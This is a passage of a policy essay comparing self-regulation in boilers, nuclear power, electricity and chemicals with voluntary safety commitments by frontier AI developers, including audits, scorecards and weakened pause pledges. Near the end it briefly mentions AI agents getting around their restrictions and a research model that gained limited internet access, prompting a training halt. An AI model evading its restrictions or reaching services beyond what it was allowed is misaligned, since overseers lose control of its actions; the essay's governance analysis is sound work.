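The institute's best-known test came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. *Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's concerns with prompting the NRC to close the plant. INPO's own account, in a letter from its president, Zack Pate, to the company's board, is less flattering. Austin (1988), the president of Philadelphia Electric, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

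INPO's inspectors reported declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984. A year later they gave the plant a 5, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that its standards were "unacceptably low". The grade improved to 4 in late 1986. *Changing Business as Usual* says that a 5 triggers a shutdown, but the plant was still running 15 months after it got one. The NRC had done no better. It criticised the plant's management in June 1986, and in November its chairman raised the matter privately with the chief executive.

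The company had meanwhile hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators behave more professionally. The engineers found operators asleep or playing video games and told the company's management, which didn't fix the problem. They then told the NRC. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the regulator received the information on 24 March 1987 and ordered a shutdown a week later. The company's own interviews included an allegation that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time.

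INPO's pressure worked much better after the shutdown. Philadelphia Electric blamed the operators and wrote a recovery plan that left its senior management mostly in place. A five-person industry panel assembled by INPO told the company that headquarters was at fault. Pate wrote the same to the company's directors and asked that his letter also go to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January 1988, saying it raised "no new substantive issues". Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, dates the president's resignation to 3 February. In March the company announced that its chief executive would retire too, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988).

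The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the company's shutdown costs at about $250 million, or roughly $10 million a month. That included the company's share of a $1.25 million fine, which was then the largest in NRC history but very small compared with the cost of keeping the plant closed.

I think Peach Bottom shows that INPO needed the regulator more than its admirers usually admit. More than two years of private criticism, including the worst possible grade, achieved little while the plant was earning money. Once the NRC closed the plant, the company needed INPO's good opinion, and INPO could press for changes at headquarters that a regulator would find harder to demand. The outcome also depended on six outsiders who were willing to report what they saw.

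Emergency shutdowns fell from 7.4 per reactor in 1980 to fewer than 3 in 1987, according to figures the industry gave the NRC. By 2010 workers' collective radiation exposure was about a sixth of its 1980s level. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO can't take credit for all of the improvement. Utilities also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, because a plant sells no electricity while it is shut down.

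Critics say the relationship became too close. POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, took the title of *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure and largely left the industry to regulate itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether a body funded by utilities can judge them impartially.

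These doubts matter more in 2026. All American nuclear utilities still belong to INPO, but *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Three others said they might join INPO's programmes but made no commitment, and one of these, Aalo Atomics, thought it was too early to commit fully. Meanwhile, the NRC's chairman cites the industry's strong safety culture to defend plans to reduce inspections, and a roundtable at the Center on Global Energy Policy (2026) concluded that recent events had challenged the NRC's independence. If the NRC relies on INPO and new companies don't join it, some reactors could get less oversight from both.

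### Electricity

Neighbouring power companies share a grid, so a mistake by one can cut off another's customers. After a large blackout in 1965, the industry set up the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) to write common rules, which companies followed voluntarily. The rules covered matters such as how quickly an operator must make the grid safe after losing a line.

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility, FirstEnergy, had allowed to grow too tall. Its alarm software had failed, and its operators didn't realise how serious the problem was. The failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity. The Taipei Times (2004) reported that American and Canadian investigators found at least seven violations of NERC's rules. For example, FirstEnergy hadn't warned its neighbours or returned its system to a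 safe state within 30 minutes. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) placed the responsibility on people and organisations rather than on trees.

At least some of the rules that mattered were therefore adequate, but nobody could make FirstEnergy follow them. The letter introducing the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* ranks mandatory rules with substantial penalties first. NERC wanted them too, and its president, quoted in Electricity Forum's *Post-blackout progress highlighted in NERC report*, called the lack of a law "the bad news". An industry body was asking for penalties against its own members, which makes sense if most of them already bore the cost of following the rules and didn't want a careless neighbour to black them out.

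Congress took nearly two years because the measure was part of a disputed energy bill. The Energy Policy Act of August 2005 made the standards mandatory under the authority of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), as Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4* explains. The first standards took effect in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

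FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to deal with a particular problem, but NERC still writes the text. This arrangement keeps the engineers' expertise and adds penalties for breaking the rules, but it also lets a weak standard stay weak for a long time. After a freeze in 2011, federal staff and NERC recommended that power plants protect their equipment from cold, but didn't require it. In February 2021 many plants in Texas froze and millions of people lost power. A mandatory cold-weather standard took effect in 2023.

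It is hard to tell how many blackouts the 2005 law has prevented. Failures as large as the one in 2003 are so rare that two decades without another could be luck. The evidence that the voluntary system failed is much stronger, because investigators could list the rules that FirstEnergy broke.

### Whether frontier AI companies meet the same conditions

Four conditions seem to have given these codes their force, although the boiler industry had only a weak form of the first.

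| Condition | Boilers | Nuclear power | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common fate among companies | Weak | Strong, through public opinion and shared liability | Strong, through the grid itself |
| Outside inspection | Insurers and state inspectors | INPO and the NRC | Audits, with penalties behind them since 2007 |
| Insurer or regulator with power | Both | Both | A regulator, since 2005 |
| Visible disaster | Brockton, 1905 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | The blackouts of 1965 and 2003 |

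A common fate among companies was neither necessary nor sufficient for a safety code to work. The boiler code worked even though owners had little reason to care about a stranger's boiler. FirstEnergy broke the rules even though power companies depended on one another completely. A company pays to trim the trees near its power lines, but much of the benefit goes to its neighbours.

Frontier AI companies only partly meet the condition of sharing a common fate. A disaster at one of them could bring strict laws for all, and voters may not distinguish between chatbots. But a smaller accident could send customers to a rival. James Ellis, who ran INPO for seven years, explains in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015) why other industries have found it hard to copy. He notes that utilities mostly serve separate regions and compete little, use nearly identical technology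 and have no trade secrets to protect. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely.

INPO's founders also issued an ultimatum that made membership effectively compulsory. The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which every major American developer except xAI has joined, according to Lawfare. The Forum has no comparable way to make xAI join or to punish a member.

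Some developers have started to admit outside evaluators, but nobody grades all of them on one scale and shows the results to their rivals. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation to argue that industry bodies can use companies' expertise to reduce risk. AI companies have that expertise, but the inspection model used by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would be hard to copy. INPO borrows many of its inspectors from other utilities, and OpenAI is unlikely to let Google's engineers spend two weeks studying its training methods. The head of the American offshore drilling regulator raised the same concern about an INPO for oil.

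Permanent inspectors would avoid that problem but would be expensive. INPO had about 400 staff and a budget of $99 million in 2010, and it matched industry pay, which would cost far more in AI. INPO also circulates lessons from inspections without naming the plant, but AI has so few developers that everyone would guess which one was involved.

There is no AI equivalent of the boiler formula, so an inspector couldn't calculate a safe limit from a few measurements. INPO's nuclear inspectors rely on experienced judgement, so the lack of a formula is a less serious obstacle than it seems. But those inspectors had already worked in plants much like the ones they inspected, and few people outside the leading AI developers have run a frontier training programme.

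The largest gap is the lack of an insurer or regulator with power. AI developers have no mutual insurer like NEIL, and no law makes them pay for one another's accidents. In the United States nobody needs a licence to train a frontier model, so no regulator can take one away. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, which is slightly less than the Peach Bottom fine and negligible for a company with billions in revenue. The European Commission has stronger powers, but only over models that the AI Act covers.

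In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework under which Congress would turn the main state laws into federal law, stop states from adding to them and strengthen CAISI as the government's evaluator of frontier models (summarised in Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). An agency that only evaluates models would resemble INPO more than the NRC. Its criticism would carry as much weight as the NRC's only if it had the power to halt a training run or the use of a model.

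The article in Lawfare suggests a different model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and a federal agency can change FINRA's rules. Compulsory membership would solve the problem of companies that stay out, as the 2005 law did for electricity. *Changing Business as Usual* describes a voluntary programme in another part of finance, under which a federal agency let large investment banks assess their own risks from 2004. The agency ended the programme in 2008 as "fundamentally flawed" after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged the housing market.

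AI hasn't had a visible disaster on the scale of the Brockton boiler explosion. The Hugging Face incident was visible mainly to specialists and injured nobody. It looks more like one of the 170 boiler explosions of 1880, which didn't produce a national code even though they killed people. Small accidents may therefore teach engineers a lot without leading to much regulation.

Waiting for a larger accident before adopting a safety code is a poor plan. ASME published its code ten years after the Brockton boiler explosion, and the power companies had no enforceable standards until almost four years after the 2003 blackout. The nuclear industry set up INPO only nine months after Three Mile Island, but that accident released little radiation, so the industry had time to learn from a near miss. An AI company might not get a warning that does so little harm, and outsiders might not see a serious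 failure inside its network.

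## Statistical studies and models of voluntary programmes

A case history can't separate the effect of a code from whatever else changed at the time, such as the better steel that made boilers stronger. Statistical studies try to do this by comparing companies that joined a voluntary programme with similar companies that didn't. Much of the best data comes from the American chemical industry, because large plants are legally required to report their toxic releases every year, whether or not their owners have joined a programme.

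### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to adopt. The code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that none of them required a company to cut pollution by a specific amount. For example, a company could have met the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less paper in its offices.

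Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment, which nobody outside the company had to check. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI companies' safety frameworks are similar in that the developer sets its own limits and largely judges for itself whether it has kept to them.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the normal level for a plant of that size in that branch of the industry.

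Members polluted more than non-members of the same size and type. They were also larger and better known. The researchers measured how well known companies were by asking business students which names they recognised. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant but small, about 0.045 points a year on a scale where firms' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8.

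Total toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and they fell faster after the Responsible Care code began. The faster decline came from companies outside the code, while members improved about as quickly as they had before. Anyone evaluating the code by the industry-wide trend alone would have mistaken it for a success.

### Why joiners differ from non-joiners

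Self-selection affects every study of a voluntary code, because companies choose whether to join. Comparing members with non-members can therefore mislead, just as comparing hospital patients with other people could suggest that hospitals make people ill. The code will look worse than it is if dirty companies join to improve their image, and better than it is if companies that were going to clean up anyway join to get credit for it.

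To deal with this, King and Lenox first adjusted for differences they could measure, such as size and past pollution, which gave the result above. They then used a "fixed effects" model, which compares each company with itself before and after it joined and so removes any permanent differences between companies. The estimate was still in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. This model relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The study is therefore good evidence that the code didn't speed up members' progress much, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

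Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used a larger sample of firms and a longer period, covering 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They used "instruments", facts that make a company more likely to join but shouldn't affect a particular plant's pollution in any other way. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local politicians force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the code becomes cheaper for the company because it has already done some of the work. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing has changed there. The researchers can compare that plant with similar plants whose owners had no such reason to join. Another instrument was whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before the code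 existed.

On this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the code. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

The assumption about Louisiana is the weak point. If Dow's engineers learn something in New Jersey and use it elsewhere, the instrument affects pollution directly and the estimate is biased. Statistical tests can detect some invalid instruments but can't prove that an instrument is valid. Even so, neither study found a benefit from the early version of Responsible Care.

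King and Lenox suggest that joining the code could make a company dirtier because campaigners and customers found it harder to tell good companies from bad ones when all of them had the same label, so members could relax their efforts. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* provides some support for this. It found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry created the code than it had just before. The code seems to have protected the industry's reputation, whether or not it reduced pollution.

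### The same code and accidents

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that Responsible Care increased pollution but reduced accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. It used pressure from pollution regulators as the instrument, assuming that this pressure pushes companies to join but doesn't otherwise affect safety. It estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%.

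They also used a simpler method, matching each member's plant with a non-member's plant that looked equally likely to join, and estimated 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates suggest the code reduced accidents, but one is more than four times the other, so the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

One plausible reason a code might reduce accidents but not pollution is that companies already want to prevent accidents. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and hurts its own staff, so a code that spreads good methods may be enough. Much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours, and cutting it often costs the company more than it saves, so companies need more than good advice. If this is right, a voluntary AI code should work better against the theft of a company's models, which the company already wants to prevent, than against harms that mostly affect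 other people.

### Outside certification

Early critics blamed the code's poor record on the lack of outside checks. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, describe how a campaign group telephoned 192 member plants in 1992 to ask nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the group repeated the calls two years later, just a quarter of plants were able and willing to give the information.

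In 2002 the association approved a stricter system. It told The Duke Chronicle that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member had to get a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years.

This allowed researchers to compare the change among members after 2005 with the change among non-members over the same years. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, made this comparison for emissions from 821 plants and found no discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but their results are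 disappointing for a reform that many people expected to fix the code.

Certification has a better record elsewhere. In *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, Michael Toffel studied ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard for which companies can get independent certification. He found that the plants that adopted it were already cleaner than average and improved further afterwards.

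One difference is that companies choose to be certified under ISO 14001, whereas Responsible Care imposed auditors on existing members, many of which had joined before there were any. Timing may also matter. According to Li and colleagues, American regulation had by 2002 come to require much of what Responsible Care did, so the auditors may have had little to add. The Responsible Care auditors also certified management systems, so a dirty plant could pass if its paperwork was in order. The AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 carries a similar risk.

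### The 33/50 programme

Governments run voluntary programmes too. In 1991 the US EPA wrote to the heads of thousands of companies, asking them to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. Companies faced no penalty for refusing or dropping out, and those that joined received a certificate and good publicity. The EPA announced that the country had reached the 50% target in 1994.

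The targets used 1988 as the baseline, so cuts that companies made in the three years before the programme also counted towards its success. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) examined 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined. Only some of the plants had made their own commitments. Releases fell, but the plants' own commitments did not contribute to the decline.

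Comparing plants within participating companies is a good way to deal with self-selection by companies. But a parent company that had promised to cut its total might have put pressure on all its plants, including the ones that hadn't signed, and the comparison would then show no effect even if the programme had worked.

Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, also used commitments by individual plants, but included plants whose parent companies had never joined. They found that participants cut releases significantly faster than non-participants. (This is Madhu Khanna, not Neha Khanna, who worked on the previous study.) Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, report that other economists thought the effect found in an earlier, favourable estimate vanished after they allowed for changes over time.

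The 33/50 programme had clear targets, a known list of chemicals and compulsory reporting by members and non-members. Two decades later, economists still disagreed about whether it had worked. Studies of AI codes are unlikely to give a clearer answer, because the codes have none of these features.

### Reviews across programmes

Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides compared results for more than 30,000 firms and found that those outside voluntary environmental programmes did 7.7% better than those inside, according to Environmental Protection magazine's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008). Self-selection could explain some of that gap. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, report that companies that join tend to be larger, more polluting and more heavily regulated than the rest. These companies have the most to gain from looking cooperative.

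Coglianese and Nash are a little more positive about the programmes themselves. They conclude that some have small benefits and that programmes work best when the government can check members' claims and companies expect regulation if they do nothing.

Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* and found that programmes with more rigorous rules did more to improve members' environmental performance. This seems to conflict with the studies of Responsible Care after 2005, but they address different questions. A strict programme may do better partly because it deters companies that don't intend to comply. Adding auditors to an existing programme wouldn't have the same effect unless such companies left.

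### Why competing companies break a code

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) names three problems that a voluntary code has to overcome. Companies with poor records may join to hide them (adverse selection). Members may stop trying once they have the label (moral hazard). Other companies may stay out and still benefit from the industry's better reputation (free riding).

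A simple example shows how competition makes the second problem worse. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, have signed a code that requires several months of safety tests before they use a new model. Each can follow the code or secretly cut the tests short to gain an advantage. The table gives their hypothetical profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B keeps the code | B cuts corners |
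|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the code** | 100, 100 | 20, 140 |
| **A cuts corners** | 140, 20 | 60, 60 |

If B keeps the code, A makes 140 by cutting corners and 100 by keeping it. If B cuts corners, A makes 60 by doing the same and 20 by keeping the code. A therefore makes 40 more by cutting corners whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both cut corners, even if neither is greedy or careless, and each makes 60 instead of the 100 it would have made if both had kept the code.

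Now suppose somebody may catch a company that cuts corners and make it pay a penalty. Keeping the code becomes the better choice when:

Chance of detection × penalty > gain from cutting corners

The gain here is $40 million. If the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty has to be more than $400 million. If it is 50%, a penalty of more than $80 million is enough. Better detection can therefore allow a much smaller penalty, which is one reason to pay for inspectors.

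A penalty below that level does not deter either company in this example. With a 10% chance of paying $300 million, the expected cost is $30 million, so cutting corners is still more profitable. Both companies do it and now make an average of $30 million each instead of $60 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million for breaking SB 53 would make no difference even if the state caught every violation, though the AI Act allows much larger fines.

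Companies can sometimes keep a code without fines if they expect to deal with each other for years. Suppose A and B play this game every year, and each will cut corners for ever if the other does so once. If A cuts corners, it makes 40 more this year but 40 less in every later year (60 instead of 100). Keeping the code is worth more to A if it values a dollar next year at more than 50 cents today. American nuclear utilities are in roughly this position, since they inspect one another and expect to be in business for decades.

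This works only if each company can see what the other does and expects the game to continue. An AI developer may not find out that a rival skipped its tests. If its managers believe that the first company to build AGI will win a permanent lead, they have little reason to fear later retaliation from a rival.

A trade association could try to impose the missing penalty, but King and Lenox note that competition law often limits its power to punish members. They think outsiders who know enough to judge a company's performance may have to impose it instead.

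### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 working paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model of teams competing to build powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of a disaster. In the model, the danger can rise when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. This complicates rules that rely on disclosure, and suggests that companies should report some facts about their progress to officials but not to the public.

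*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han et al., 2022) examines voluntary promises using a model in which companies advance step by step towards a large prize. A safe company pays for precautions and moves more slowly than an unsafe one, which risks a setback that destroys its gains. Companies tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more.

How companies behave depends mainly on the risk of a setback. When it is high, they take precautions for their own sake. When it is low, everyone does better by going fast. In between, companies face a dilemma like the one in the table, where they would do better as a group by being safe but each one gains by speeding up. Punishing all unsafe companies helps in the middle case but holds back useful work when the risk is low, and regulators often won't know which case applies.

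Han and co-authors therefore let companies in their model choose whether to make a binding promise to be safe, with punishment only for those who break it. This led to good outcomes in all the short races they considered, because companies can avoid promising when precautions aren't worthwhile and can trust one another's promises when they are.

In the model, companies choose whether to join, but those that break their promise are detected and punished. The result therefore supports voluntary codes with this kind of enforcement, though it is sometimes taken as support for voluntary codes in general. Responsible Care had no such punishment. The model's measure of a good outcome also depends largely on how well the developers do, so fast development can count as good even if the public would bear most of the harm from an accident.

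A later model, from *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) by Zainab Alalawi, Han and others, adds users and regulators who also follow their own interests. In this model, developers build trustworthy systems only if regulators have a reason to do their job properly. That reason could be government rewards for good regulators, or users refusing to trust a system when its regulator is weak.

None of these models uses data from real AI companies. They can show that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions and help identify which assumptions matter, but a government can't use them to determine how large a fine should be.

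### Rare and severe harms

Pollution is unusually easy to study because thousands of plants produce some every year. Severe accidents are harder to study, and King and Lenox did not use them to measure performance because they are too rare to reveal much about a particular firm. But the accident study implies that, without the code, about 4% of plants would have had a serious accident each year, which is often enough for statistical analysis across thousands of plants.

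A catastrophe caused by frontier AI would be much rarer than this, and there are far fewer companies to observe. Suppose ten developers follow a code for five years, which gives 50 developer-years of data. If the true risk of catastrophe is 1% per developer per year, there is a 61% chance of seeing none. If the code halves the risk, that chance rises to 78%. The most likely result is no catastrophe either way, so a researcher couldn't tell whether the code had worked. Even an annual risk of nearly 6% per developer would be compatible with 50 developer-years without a catastrophe.

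Researchers would also have few non-members to compare with members. Almost every major American developer belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and xAI alone is too small a control group. Self-selection matters less when nearly every company joins, but then nobody can tell what members would have done without the code.

Researchers could count more common events, such as security breaches or cases where an AI agent gets around its restrictions. This would help, but Responsible Care shows that one harm can be a poor proxy for another. Someone with only the pollution data would have concluded that the code was useless or worse, and missed a possible reduction in fatal accidents. An AI code could instead reduce minor incidents without changing the risk of a catastrophe.

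The size of the effects in these studies therefore doesn't carry over to AI, but the reasons companies did little in return for a label probably do, since they depend on competition and weak checks, which frontier AI also has. Governments can make future studies easier by requiring all frontier developers, including those that have signed no code, to report the same kinds of incident. Without compulsory pollution reports, researchers would have had little except members' self-assessments to show whether Responsible Care had reduced pollution.

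## Audits of what AI developers promised and did

In the spring of 2023, specialists in AI safety largely agreed on what companies trying to build AGI should do. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts to rate 50 statements about these companies' practices, and 51 replied. Average support across the statements was 85%, and 98% of respondents agreed at least somewhat with seven of the practices, including tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits of models.

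About half of the respondents worked for AI developers. They were the most enthusiastic group, averaging 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.36 for people in civil society and 1.16 for academics. They were less enthusiastic than academics about notifying the state before deploying a powerful system, rating it 0.5 compared with 1.5. The groups were too small for this gap to be statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence of a difference.

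Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording of their survey statements had raised agreement. People can easily support outside audits when a statement doesn't specify who the auditors are, what they may see or what happens if a model fails. The respondents also gave their personal views, and their employers hadn't adopted everything they endorsed. Most thought developers should have a chief risk officer and a board risk committee, but Schuett and colleagues found no public evidence of either at the companies.

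### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the Biden White House, including promises to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect model weights from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest with their co-authors. They used only material the companies had published by the end of 2024.

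The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. The Forum's members are mostly the largest developers and publish the most about their models, so this gap doesn't show that joining the Forum improved their conduct.

Wang and colleagues scored a practice as zero if they found no public evidence of it. But only one of the eight promises was to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and still scored badly. They acknowledge this, but argue that companies that make public promises should be ready to show how they have kept them. That is reasonable, but it means the scores measure evidence of good conduct more than the conduct itself.

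Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The study gives their average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual scores show that 17% is correct. There were three questions on the subject, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points between them. Three companies earned two points each, two earned one each and eleven earned none, for a total of eight points, or 17%.

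Some of these companies may have had good security but kept quiet about it because the details could help thieves. But three of them disclosed two of the three practices, so the need for secrecy at best partly excuses the eleven that disclosed nothing.

High scores could also mislead. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and pictures, many because they made no models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, even though the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the promise was too vague for a stricter test.

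The promises of July 2023 applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model already released. A company whose models never surpassed GPT-4 could have argued that it had promised nothing. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own best one, which closed most of that loophole.

The study can't show how much the promises changed what companies did. The companies might have done much of this anyway, and there are no comparable scores for their practices before July 2023. Responsible Care posed a similar problem, but researchers at least had pollution data for companies outside the code.

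### Counting frameworks after Seoul

A lack of public information is easier to interpret for the Seoul summit, because companies promised there to publish their safety frameworks. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) set a deadline of the next summit, in France in February 2025. Any company that had not published a framework by then had broken its promise, regardless of what it was doing in private.

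The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, compared the sixteen original signatories' documents with the text they had signed. It found that most, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed published documents from both Meta and xAI, though xAI's was marked as a draft. The results differ because METR recorded whether a document existed, while the Midas Project checked whether it contained what the company had promised.

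Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty signatories. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published policies in the summer of 2025, so eight signatories still had none about six months after the deadline. Some of the published policies contained disclaimers so broad that it was unclear whether the company had committed to anything.

The Seoul text lets companies change their approach as the science develops, provided they say so publicly and give their reasons. A company could therefore remove the strictest part of its framework without breaking the Seoul promise. This flexibility was sensible in 2024, when nobody had much experience of writing such frameworks, but the text set no minimum that revised frameworks had to meet.

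### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for stricter AI rules, publishes the most regular scorecard. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. The evidence came from public material up to 3 June and from the institute's survey of the companies. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

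| Company | Overall grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The four companies that didn't answer the survey took the bottom four places, averaging 0.58, while the five that answered averaged 1.83. Companies that care little about safety may not bother with surveys, or the reviewers may have had less information to give them credit for. The institute's published method has no rule for missing information. Each reviewer chose how to weight the evidence, and the individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much each explanation accounts for the gap. Answering the survey didn't guarantee a good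 grade, since Z.ai answered and finished only a hundredth of a point above Alibaba, which didn't.

Axios notes that several of the reviewers are well known for their concerns about advanced AI. A different panel might well have been more generous, especially on "existential safety", where no company's published score was above a D+. Mistral complained that the Index penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers choose the safeguards. That is a fair objection to any indicator of how a company monitors its users, but it doesn't explain why Mistral still hadn't published the full safety framework it had promised in Seoul.

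The Index's reviewers graded companies against the reviewers' own idea of adequate safety, not against the companies' promises. A company can therefore keep every promise and still fail, and it can't improve its grade by promising less.

### Rewriting the promise to pause

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. This is the reviewers' most serious finding, and readers can check it against the companies' own documents.

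In its first framework, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In version 3.0, from early 2026, it dropped the promise to pause even if other developers did not. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might adjust its framework's requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that its precautions would protect society only if other developers took similar ones.

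Stuart Russell of Berkeley, one of the reviewers, said that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is "demonstrably unsafe". His claim goes further than the text of OpenAI's clause, but the clause leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival's safeguards are comparable and how far to relax its own.

The companies' reasoning is coherent, and the race models in the previous section partly support it. But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals. If they all make their promises conditional on what their rivals do, one careless company can release the rest from their obligations, and xAI, for example, already has a failing grade.

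The frameworks have improved in other ways. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misaligned models and internal use, and Meta's explains in more detail how the company identifies risks. The reviewers credited Anthropic with committing to outside audits, but still complained that some frameworks lacked measurable thresholds and that OpenAI's leaders could overrule its internal safety advisers.

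Companies have also carried out some of their if-then commitments. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make dangerous weapons. The protections cost money and inconvenienced some customers. Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the model.

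**OpenAI's two pauses.** On 18 August 2026, a few weeks after the Index criticised OpenAI for weakening its pledge to pause, the company announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

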